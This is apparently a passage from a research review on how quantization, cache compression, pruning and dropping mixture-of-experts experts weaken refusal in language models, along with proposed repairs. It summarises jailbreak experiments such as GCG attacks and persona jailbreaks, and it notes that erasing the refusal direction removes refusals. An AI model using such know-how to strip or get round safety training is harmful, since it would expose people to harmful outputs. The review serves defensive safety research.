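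The results are evidence against each model having a fixed tendency to shift the same way under any disturbance of this size. This evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama-3.2-3B may still have some such tendency, since all three shuffled builds shifted the same way as the real one, by almost half as much on average. Bits per weight and loss of likelihood don't explain the shifts, and the models' activations along the direction associated with refusal didn't predict which builds would shift.

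Results from other quantizers were also mixed. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points, close to the default build, but left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged at +1.0. MXFP4 caused no forced-start shift in Qwen2.5-3B but lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16.0 points. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either setting, although it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. The default format with groups of 32 uses the same 5.0 bits per weight as Q4_K_M, but it shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1 points.

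Audits may disagree partly because teams that quantize the same model with different software, groups or tuning samples end up with different errors, which may push refusal in different directions. Hong and colleagues' unstable GPTQ scores, which depended on the tuning sample, fit this explanation. It might also explain part of the gap between Al Hakim and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B builds and Banterhearts's, though nobody has compared the errors in those builds.

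These results may not hold more widely. Kaya studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and ran the controls in two settings, with one reply per prompt and deterministic decoding. If larger models have wider refusal margins, as larger reward models do for preferences, the same push would change fewer replies. Kaya also chose Llama's free start for the confirmatory test because of a striking result on 200 development prompts, although the 400 test prompts were new.

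Testing each model with a few dozen random noise draws, some mirrored and scaled like the rounding error, would show whether real quantizers change refusal more than chance does. Until someone runs that test, the margin model is a reasonable guide to which prompts are fragile, but it does poorly at predicting whether a given build will refuse more or less.

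## Measurements inside the model and attempts at repair

A model's activations might predict whether a build will refuse more or less than its original, even if margins can't. Several researchers have measured the internal signal that controls refusal before and after quantization. Others have tried to restore lost refusals by protecting or altering part of the model. These repairs can also help identify the cause, because if restoring one part brings refusals back, damage to that part probably contributed to the loss.

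### The refusal direction

A language model's residual stream carries intermediate results from layer to layer as a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's vector space controls refusal. Erasing this direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

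Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the same method on compressed models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

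Here $x(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$, $H$ is the harmful set and $B$ the harmless one. This gives one candidate for each combination of layer and position. They then tried each candidate on 32 more harmful prompts and 32 more harmless ones, and kept the one that was best at both suppressing refusal when removed and causing it when added.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 3), which average (2, 3). The harmful average minus the harmless average is (4, 0), so the refusal direction points along the first number. A prompt's projection is how far its activation lies along that direction, which here is 5 and 7 for the harmful prompts and 1 and 3 for the harmless ones.

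Cosine similarity compares the directions found in two models:

$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\|r\|\,\|r'\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so 0.97 is strong evidence that the quantized model still separates harmful from harmless requests along nearly the same line as the original. But this doesn't mean that the two models refuse equally often. In the table, the toy model refuses when a projection exceeds a threshold, and the cosine with the original direction is exactly 1 in every row.

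| Version | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Threshold | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and 7 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 of 2 |
| All activations shifted by −2 | 3 and 5 | −1 and 1 | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| All activations halved | 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Later layers respond less | 5 and 7 | 1 and 3 | 6 | 1 of 2 |

Subtracting one average from the other cancels any shift common to all prompts. Halving the activations halves the length of the difference but leaves the cosine unchanged. The calculation also covers only the activations at one layer, not what later layers do with them.

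### Builds that keep the direction and lose refusals

Chhabra and Khalili quantized Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct with LLM.int8() and AWQ. In all four builds, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.990 to 0.996 with the original, and the best layer and token position stayed the same. Removing and adding the direction still worked as in the original models. The similarity was much lower in pruned models, at 0.34 to 0.90, and Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. However, they report attack success only for the pruned and original models, so their data don't show whether the four quantized builds refused less.

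Kadadekar's data cover both the direction and the behavior. The cosine stayed above 0.97 in all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, although each had lost at least 12 points of refusal by the keyword rule and one had lost 68. A well-preserved direction therefore does not guarantee preserved refusal, unless the losses are an artifact. They may be partly that, because the refusal losses were calculated against baselines that ran in Ollama, whereas the direction measurements compared models within Transformers. Any loss caused by the change of program would not appear in the direction measurements.

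If the losses are real, the toy example suggests where to look for them. Kadadekar leaves the length of the direction to future work, and those measurements would also miss a common shift or a weaker response in later layers. A direct test of the signal's strength would be to amplify the direction in a build that has lost refusals and see whether they return. Chhabra and Khalili's repair does this, but they tried it only on pruned models.

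Kadadekar tried three other measurements on the same builds. Two of them were the change in first-token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the reply) and drift in several measures of confidence. Neither distinguished the seven builds that had lost refusal while keeping their text quality.

This negative result is weaker than it looks, because the only other quantized builds in the sample were four versions of Qwen2.5 whose refusal rates had also fallen, by 14 to 48 points, and whose text quality had declined. Even a measurement that tracked refusal perfectly could have failed to tell the two groups apart. Kadadekar also found almost no correlation (−0.14) between the cosine and an index of how much the wording of refusals had changed. With eleven quantized builds, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

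In the last measurement, Kadadekar did find that quantization error was 1.39 times as large in safety-associated neurons as in the rest. Safety-associated neurons here are the 5% in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The excess was about the same in both groups of builds, so it doesn't predict which builds keep their text quality while losing refusals. It may also not be specific to safety, because neurons that react strongly to any contrast may have larger weights or activations, and so larger errors. Repeating the measurement with neurons chosen for an unrelated contrast, such as questions versus statements, would test this.

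For each prompt, Kaya took each build's activation just before generation started and projected it onto the original model's refusal direction. These per-prompt projections can detect the shifts that a cosine misses. The more a build complies, the lower its projections should be.

| Model and setting | Build | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
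| | Mirrored error | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| | Half-size error | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| | Doubled error | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free start | 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| | Mirrored error | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| | Doubled error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

The first four rows fit the prediction well. But MXFP4 and one build with random Gaussian error each lowered Qwen's projection by three-quarters as much as the default 4-bit build did, without making Qwen more compliant. Outside the doubled build, Qwen's projection dropped most in the free start, where its behavior did not change significantly. In Llama, the build that changed behavior most moved the projection in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Across all of Kaya's builds, the correlation between projection and compliance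 was −0.44 for Qwen (15 builds, not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (14 builds, barely significant).

A lower projection changes a reply only if the model was already close to complying, and one set of prompts may contain more such cases than another, which could explain some of the mismatch. But this difference between prompts can't explain why MXFP4 and the default build differ on the same prompts. Rounding must also be changing something that the projection doesn't measure, perhaps the layers after the measurement. For now, neither the angle of the refusal direction nor the position along it can replace a refusal test.

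### Quantizing only the key-value cache

Cache quantization allows a cleaner experiment, because the weights stay at 16 bits and researchers can compress the cache one layer at a time. In eleven models, Xu and colleagues measured how often a refusal at full precision turned into compliance when they quantized the cache.

Perplexity did not reliably indicate how many refusals a model had lost. It barely rose when Mistral-7B lost refusals with a 4-bit cache, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache although its perplexity had climbed to 31. Qwen-2.5-7B already collapsed at 6 bits, but its perplexity made the damage obvious by rising to 1,803 times its normal value. A model in that state can hardly write sensible text, so many of its lost refusals may be nonsense rather than help with a harmful request.

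Qwen also lost refusals in vLLM, a popular program that companies use to serve models. One 8-bit floating-point cache format turned 30.3% of Qwen's refusals into compliance, and a more precise one turned 7.1%. Simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels turned only 0.2%. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for range, which leaves fewer for precision. The audits found that quantizing weights to 8 bits is usually harmless, but this evidently does not extend to every 8-bit cache.

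To find where the damage arises, the researchers quantized one layer's cache to 3 bits and left the rest at 16. They used a coarse scheme here, with a single scale for the whole layer, so the figures show how sensitive the layers are relative to each other, not how much a deployed model would lose.

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost from that layer alone | Layers that each lose over 10% |
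|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | first of 28 | 68.8% | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | fourth of 32 | 34.2% | 12 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32nd of 48 | 23.5% | 33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | second of 42 | 5.4% | 0 |

Quantizing layers beyond the first added almost no loss in Qwen, but in Yi losses built up gradually, reaching 73.5% after the first ten layers. Xu and colleagues infer that refusal ranges from concentrated to distributed, depending on how the developer trained the model after pretraining, not on its architecture.

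Most of the damage came from the keys, which determine how strongly the model attends to each earlier token. Quantizing only the keys reproduced 76% to 102% of the loss in eight of the nine main models. If the keys are wrong, the model may attend to the wrong parts of a request when it begins its reply.

With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused more safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones. A shift along the refusal direction that is the same for all prompts can't explain this, because it would make the model refuse more of both kinds or fewer of both. The model's activations must have stopped separating safe prompts from unsafe ones properly.

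### Outlier channels and the repairs they suggest

A channel is one of the numbers that make up each key or value. When channels share a scale, the few outlier channels make small values in the others round to zero, just as a single large weight does to small weights in its group. If refusal depends on channels with small values, outliers in the same layer can therefore destroy it unless each channel has its own scale.

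Xu and colleagues derive how much separate scales should help. Rounding with step $\Delta$ produces an average squared error of about $\Delta^2/12$, and the step is proportional to the range it has to cover. With a shared scale, every channel's squared error is therefore proportional to $R^2$, where $R$ is the widest range in the layer. With separate scales, each channel's error is proportional to its own range squared. The share of the error that separate scales remove from the refusal channels $S$ is

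$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

where $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of those channels. If they have a tenth of the widest range, separate scales remove 99% of their error. If refusal relies on the outlier channels themselves, the gain is close to zero.

Because nobody knows exactly which channels carry refusal, the researchers measured how much the loss of refusals shrank when they quantized the most sensitive layer with separate scales instead of shared ones. In DeepSeek-7B, the loss fell by 87.5%, from 33.3% of refusals to about 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell by 54.5%, which still left about 31% of refusals lost. The researchers interpreted a large reduction as a sign that refusal lies outside the outlier channels, and a small one as a sign that it lies within them.

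The account is more convincing for the high values, because no model scored below 50% and so none is a clear example of refusal that depends on outliers. The reasoning also has a gap. A shared scale fits outlier channels well, which explains why separate scales wouldn't help them, but it also means that a model relying on those channels should not have lost many refusals in the first place. The account has some support from a comparison of only two models, in which the quantization error pointed 8.2 times more strongly along the refusal direction in the model with a low value than in the one with a high value.

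The protocol chooses a repair based on the diagnosis. When separate scales help, it gives each group of 64 channels its own scale, which takes less memory than one scale per channel. When they help less, it keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The table shows the results on AdvBench for seven of the nine main models.

| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Extra cache memory | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
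|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

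The headline figure of 97% recovery is for Gemma. Qwen recovered slightly more with a different repair, while Mistral recovered only about half of its losses. The repairs slow the model by less than 1%, and finding the right one takes about 35 minutes on a graphics card.

Qwen and Gemma provide the best evidence that the location of the damage matters, because each responds to one repair and hardly at all to the other. Grouped scales recover only 2.4% of Qwen's losses, and keeping the first two layers at 16 bits recovers only 13.9% of Gemma's. The protocol was developed without any models from OLMo-2-7B's family, but it also chose grouped scales for that model and recovered 97.2% of its losses. Its rules are looser than this result suggests, because as written they prescribe both a 16-bit layer and grouped scales for a model like Yi-1.5-9B, which received only grouped scales.

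Locating the damage also doesn't show that it is specific to refusal. Qwen's perplexity soared as it lost refusals, so protecting its first two layers probably rescued the whole model. Mistral is a better test because its text stayed normal while it lost refusals. The repair recovered the least in Mistral, and keeping its three most sensitive layers at 16 bits reduced the loss only from 15.2% to 13.7%. The outlier account therefore explains general collapse better than it explains a loss of refusal that perplexity doesn't detect.

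### Repairing quantized weights

Weights are harder to repair than a cache because nobody can test billions of them one by one, so researchers use gradients to estimate which weights matter for safety. Q-resafe, cited in this report mainly for its audit of Llama-2 and Gemma, combines such a score with further training. Al Hakim and colleagues describe it as patching a quantized model with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Even complete success would not show where rounding had done its damage, because training can teach a model to refuse through a different mechanism without repairing the original one.

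Al Hakim and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their critical-weight protection keeps selected weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. A weight's safety score is

$$\text{score}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

where each $I$ is the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to the weight $\theta$. A large squared gradient means that a small change in the weight would change the loss a lot. The safety loss comes from AdvBench and the general loss from ordinary instructions, with 128 examples of each. Subtracting the second term favors weights that matter more for safety than for everything else. The method adds a similar score for fairness and, in the main experiments, protects the top 60% of weights.

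The shares of safe replies on MultiJail, the multilingual set of harmful requests, show what the method recovered.

| Model | Language | Full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
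| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

Undoing rounding damage should return Llama to its full-precision score, but the protected build gave safe replies to 66.1% of the Korean requests, compared with 15.2% for the original. Something other than restoration must account for most of that gain. Rounding only the unprotected weights may create a new error pattern that pushes Llama towards refusal, as happened with some of Kaya's builds. The model may also have become more reluctant to answer anything in Korean or Arabic, which would raise its score because a refusal always counts as safe. Testing it on harmless requests in those languages would show whether it has.

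Usefulness in English did not fall. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model, the protected Llama build won 74.4% of comparisons, against 66.8% for full precision and 72.1% for plain AWQ. The main drawback is memory use. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, so the model shrinks by only 30% instead of 75%. Protecting 20% of the weights brings the average down to 6.4 bits. Both averages leave out the space needed to record which weights are protected. On Llama, protecting 20% still lowered attack success on Do-Not-Answer from 6.0% with plain AWQ to 4.8%, but the SafetyBench score fell by about two points.

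Al Hakim and colleagues also protected the weights that Q-resafe's scoring rule selects, without using Q-resafe's training step. On Llama, Q-resafe's rule gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer at all three levels of protection, while their own rule did better on HEx-PHI. Protecting either selection can thus help, so a gain from protecting certain weights is weak evidence that those weights are the ones responsible.

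A control that reversed the fairness score is more informative. It protected the weights least specific to fairness, and made fairness worse than plain AWQ did, even though 60% of the weights had no rounding error. The choice of weights therefore matters, and removing some of the error can do more harm than removing none. Running the same control for refusal, or protecting a random 60% of the weights, would show whether the safety gains depend on the score.

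The method's effect on GPTQ looks more like an ordinary repair. In Qwen2.5-7B, protection lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 15.0% to 13.7%, compared with 12.7% at full precision. That reverses a little over half of the increase caused by quantization, but it amounts to only about four of 300 replies.

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, repaired damage caused by fine-tuning. People often adapt a quantized model by freezing its weights and training a small set of new ones, called a LoRA adapter. Le trained adapters for the full-precision Llama-2-7B Chat and a GPTQ-quantized version on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The training eliminated most refusals in both models.

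The first repair, SafeLoRA, subtracts the base model's weights from those of the chat model built on it. The difference reflects what the developer's training added, including refusal, and defines a subspace of weight changes that should be compatible with that training. SafeLoRA projects the adapter onto this subspace where the adapter differs too much from it. The second repair, SPLoRA, uses another similarity measure to find the layers where the adapter conflicts with safety, and removes or replaces the adapter there. The table gives attack success and the summary score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries.

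| Model | Adapter | Attack success | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Unrepaired | 89.4% | 41.2 |
| Full precision | SafeLoRA | 0.2% | 45.2 |
| Full precision | SPLoRA | 0.4% | 42.7 |
| GPTQ | Unrepaired | 83.7% | 44.4 |
| GPTQ | SafeLoRA | 0.2% | 44.1 |
| GPTQ | SPLoRA | 0.0% | 42.9 |

The repairs lowered the GPTQ build's summary quality by at most 1.5 points. Because they changed only the adapter, their success shows that the damage lay there rather than in the rounded weights. They worked on the GPTQ build even though the subspace was computed from full-precision weights. This fits the finding that quantization leaves the refusal direction nearly intact, though the result comes from a single model. Le proposes computing the subspace from the quantized weights instead, but has not yet tested whether that works better.

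Rounding could still make a model easier to damage through later fine-tuning. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose their safety training much more readily during fine-tuning than full-precision models. It attributes this to the rounding error, which first shifts the model away from safe behavior and then distorts the path that training takes. To reduce the initial shift, it proposes initializing the adapter with values that combine the quantization error with a projection onto safety-related weights. In Le's experiment, however, the full-precision model ended up slightly worse than the quantized one. But the 100 harmful examples damaged both models so badly that a difference in fragility would have been hard to see. Fine-tuning on harmless data would be a more sensitive test.

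## Experiments on pruned models

Deleting a weight usually changes a model more than rounding it does. In the earlier four-weight example, rounding to 4 bits leaves a total squared error of 0.0021, while deleting the two smallest weights leaves 0.0160, nearly eight times as much. The evidence is mixed on whether pruning therefore damages refusal more than quantization. A large audit from 2024 suggests that it does, but another study from the same year found that pruned models resisted jailbreaks better than the originals.

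### Opposite findings in 2024

Hong and colleagues pruned the three 13-billion-parameter models that they quantized for their audit. They used magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, all in the 2:4 pattern, which removes half the weights and should make a model about as small as its 8-bit version. The 8-bit versions lost less than 3 points on every measure, while the pruned models lost more than 5 points on at least three measures. Most results differed between models. Fairness, for instance, improved considerably in Vicuna but not in the other two.

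Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights in three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, making 2,250 prompts. Llama-2 Chat refused most often before pruning and also improved the most, by 8.5% on average. Its refusals peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, while Mistral, the least resistant before pruning, hardly changed.

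The case that pruning helps Llama-2 resist jailbreaks depends on the 2,250 prompts, because two other tests add little support. When Hasan and colleagues put AdvBench requests into their jailbreaks, the model refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. They also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a request, on ten requests. It succeeded four times against the original model, and 5, 4, 0 and 4 times at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the drop to zero, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.09.

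### How much each study removed

The choice of model or pruning method can't easily explain the conflict, because both studies used Wanda and both tested Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna, though at different sizes. The amounts they removed differ by much more than the figures of 20% and 50% would imply. Hasan and colleagues' best setting removed 20% of the weights in the attention layers only. Those layers hold about a third of Llama-2-7B's weights, so this was roughly 6% of the model.

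The smallest weights also contribute little. If weights follow a bell curve and pruning deletes the smallest, a rough calculation gives the squared error as a share of the weights' total squared size:

| Change to a layer's weights | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | under 0.01% |
| Deleting 20% | 0.4% |
| Rounding to 4 bits in groups of 64 | about 1% |
| Deleting 30% | 1.5% |
| Deleting 50%, no pattern | 7% |
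| Deleting 50%, 2:4 pattern | 13% |

Wanda's error would be somewhat larger by this measure, because Wanda keeps some small weights that have large inputs. Even so, Hong and colleagues compared a very large disturbance with a tiny one. Hasan and colleagues' best setting disturbed the attention layers less than 4-bit rounding would have, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The 2:4 pattern affects accuracy, as does the level of sparsity. In *LLMCBench*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) pruned two base models to 50% sparsity with and without the pattern. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

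| Model | Method | Original | 50%, no pattern | 50%, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda | 40.5% | 29.7% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | SparseGPT | 40.5% | 34.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda | 61.4% | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SparseGPT | 61.4% | 48.3% | 28.3% |

Both models do little better than guessing with the pattern. Hong and colleagues' larger models may have degraded less, but some of their loss in trustworthiness probably reflects general damage to the models.

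Pruning also saves less memory in practice than its sparsity implies. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the 2:4 version of Llama-2-7B took up 12.55 GB, the same as the original, because the software stored the zeros. The 8-bit versions made with GPTQ and AWQ took up about 6.7 GB. Only one of the three serving programs they tried ran the 2:4 models faster. Scattered zeros, like those in Hasan and colleagues' models, are even harder to exploit, so those models are better seen as an experiment on refusal than as a practical way to save memory.

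### Whether a weaker model fails to follow the jailbreak

The two studies also measured different things. Hong and colleagues define refusal broadly, including answers in the wrong format, and score refusals differently depending on the test. A refusal counts as wrong in the test of robustness to misleading text, as safe in the privacy test, and as recognising an immoral action in the ethics test. A damaged model can therefore lose points on one dimension and gain them on another just by ignoring the answer format.

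Hong and colleagues did find one benefit of pruning. Pruned copies of Llama-2 Chat classified deliberately misleading text more accurately, a result they compare to Hasan and colleagues' finding. But the unpruned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 Chat also beat the 13-billion-parameter version by more than 5 points on this test, so a less capable model can evidently score better without any special benefit from pruning.

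Hasan and colleagues' result might have a similar explanation. A jailbreak works only if the model follows it, for instance by adopting a persona with no rules. A slightly damaged model might follow such instructions less closely and refuse instead. Hasan and colleagues reject this explanation because Llama-2's abilities barely changed at 20% sparsity. MMLU fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, school mathematics from 19.7% to 18.2%, and the score for finding numbers in documents of about 2,000 tokens from 52.2% to 52.0%.

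The scoring also rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that the pruned models appeared safer because they produced nonsense. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, counted irrelevant and incorrect attempts as successful jailbreaks, so nonsense would have made a model appear less safe. In one published example, the pruned model even opens with its persona's name before refusing.

However, none of these benchmarks tests whether a model can follow elaborate role-play instructions. In Hasan and colleagues' measurements inside Llama-2, the pruned model's tokens for the harmful task attended more to each other and less to the surrounding jailbreak text, an effect that also peaked at 20% sparsity. The pruned model also assigned the jailbreak text a lower probability. Hasan and colleagues interpret these changes as regularisation, in which pruning removes details the model has overfitted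 and helps it handle unfamiliar prompts. But the changes also fit the explanation they reject, because a model that had simply become worse at using the jailbreak text could show them too.

Putting harmless requests into the same ten jailbreaks would help to separate these explanations. If the pruned model also refused those more often, it would have become more likely to refuse prompts written in that style, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama did, and no better at detecting harmful requests. If it answered them but dropped the persona, it would have become worse at following the jailbreak.

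Chance could also have contributed to the gain. Kaya's experiments suggest that a fixed error no larger than that of 4-bit rounding can move refusal by several points in either direction, depending on the error's pattern. The copies at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity are not independent tests, because Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights first, so each copy lacks most of the weights missing from the one before. Pruning the same model with several tuning samples would show whether the gain persists.

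### Which weights are removed

If refusal depends on a small part of the model, the amount removed is a poor guide to how pruning will affect it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this dependence in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, summarise that work as showing that removing as little as 3% of the parameters can compromise safety. Hasan and colleagues removed about twice that share of Llama-2 and refusals rose, so which weights are removed can matter more than how many. Ordinary pruning methods neither target nor protect the weights that refusal needs.

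Patel and colleagues modified probe pruning, which first runs a small part of each input through a few layers to decide which channels to skip for that input. Their version, alignment-aware probe pruning, checks whether the input resembles known harmful prompts and, if it does, exempts a reserved set of channels from pruning. They tested it on Llama-2-7B Chat, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B, removing 30% of the channels in the layers they pruned.

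Llama-2 refused 57% of WildJailbreak prompts with the protection, 38% under ordinary probe pruning and 32% when the channels were chosen at random. Compared with ordinary probe pruning, the protection produced relative increases in refusal rate of 37% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma. On Llama-2, ordinary probe pruning did only slightly better than random choice, which suggests that preserving the channels that matter for general text does little to preserve refusal.

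More refusals are an improvement only if they fall on the right prompts, so Patel and colleagues also scored the pruned copies with the unpruned model as the standard:

| Model | Pruning at 30% | Accuracy | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Ordinary | 62.4% | 31.3% |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Protected | 74.1% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 82.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Protected | 85.8% | 9.2% |

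After ordinary pruning, Llama-2 made the wrong decision about whether to refuse 37.6% of the time. Its false acceptance rate was 31.3%. If that rate covers only the prompts that should be refused, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the false acceptance and false refusal rates, so the false refusal rate must be above 37.6%. Pruning would then have made Llama-2 worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more compliant. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for Llama-2, but they support the same conclusion.

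The protection reduces this damage but leaves much of it. It also depends on a check that recognises harmful prompts. Patel and colleagues built this check from WildJailbreak prompts and tested it on other prompts from the same collection, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

### Running fewer experts

Companies that serve mixture-of-experts models can run fewer experts for each token, which saves time without deleting anything. In vLLM, this takes one line of configuration. As with cache quantization, a test of the model file under default settings would miss any effect of this change.

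*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models. On the six models it timed, keeping about two thirds of the usual experts made generation 15 to 28% faster with eight requests at a time. It then gave the models 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful for the seven models in the main test. The last column shows whether each model rescales the weights of the experts it runs so that they add up to a fixed total.

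| Model | Experts kept | Harmful replies, all experts | Change in points | Rescales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 | no |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 | no |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 | yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 | yes |

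The first three increases and the last two decreases are statistically significant. Repeated runs of the unmodified models never differed by more than 2.75 points. MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. When humans labeled the responses, the rise was 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE but only 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the smaller rise is not significant. The effect also depends on the prompt, since Qwen1.5-MoE's rate did not change on plain requests.

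Whether a model rescales its router's weights after experts are dropped helps to explain which models become less safe. Suppose a router gives four experts the weights 0.30, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.70. Dropping the last expert leaves 0.62, so the experts' combined contribution shrinks by about a tenth. A model that rescales restores the total. To separate the effect of this shrinkage from that of losing experts, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues kept every expert but reduced the weights. This raised harmful compliance in all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the total raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE.

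Most of the damage occurs while the model processes the prompt and produces the first token. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 replies turned from safe to harmful, and 92 of them differed from the original at the first token. When all the experts ran for the prompt and the first token, and fewer ran afterwards, harmful replies rose by at most 0.9 points in any of the three affected models. Dropping experts also moved the activation at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards the harmless side. Restoring its position along that direction removed 97% of the first-token increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. The refusal direction explains this change much better than it did the shifts in Kaya's quantized models, perhaps because a weaker expert contribution affects every prompt in a similar way.

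The proposed repair, SafeStart, runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply. On 889 new requests, SafeStart reduced the increase in harmful compliance from 21.4 to 0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 10.3 to 0.8 in OLMoE and from 5.8 to 2.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed with 8 or 32 requests at a time. But it can fail when a jailbreak sets the opening words of the reply. In one such test on Ling-lite, harmful compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it.

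A general loss of ability doesn't account for the effect, because Qwen1.5-MoE's official quantized build (4-bit GPTQ) lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 points. These results don't show how permanently deleting or merging experts, which is a different operation, affects refusal. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Szentmiklossy and colleagues as evidence that it also degrades safety.

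### Training refusal into more of the network

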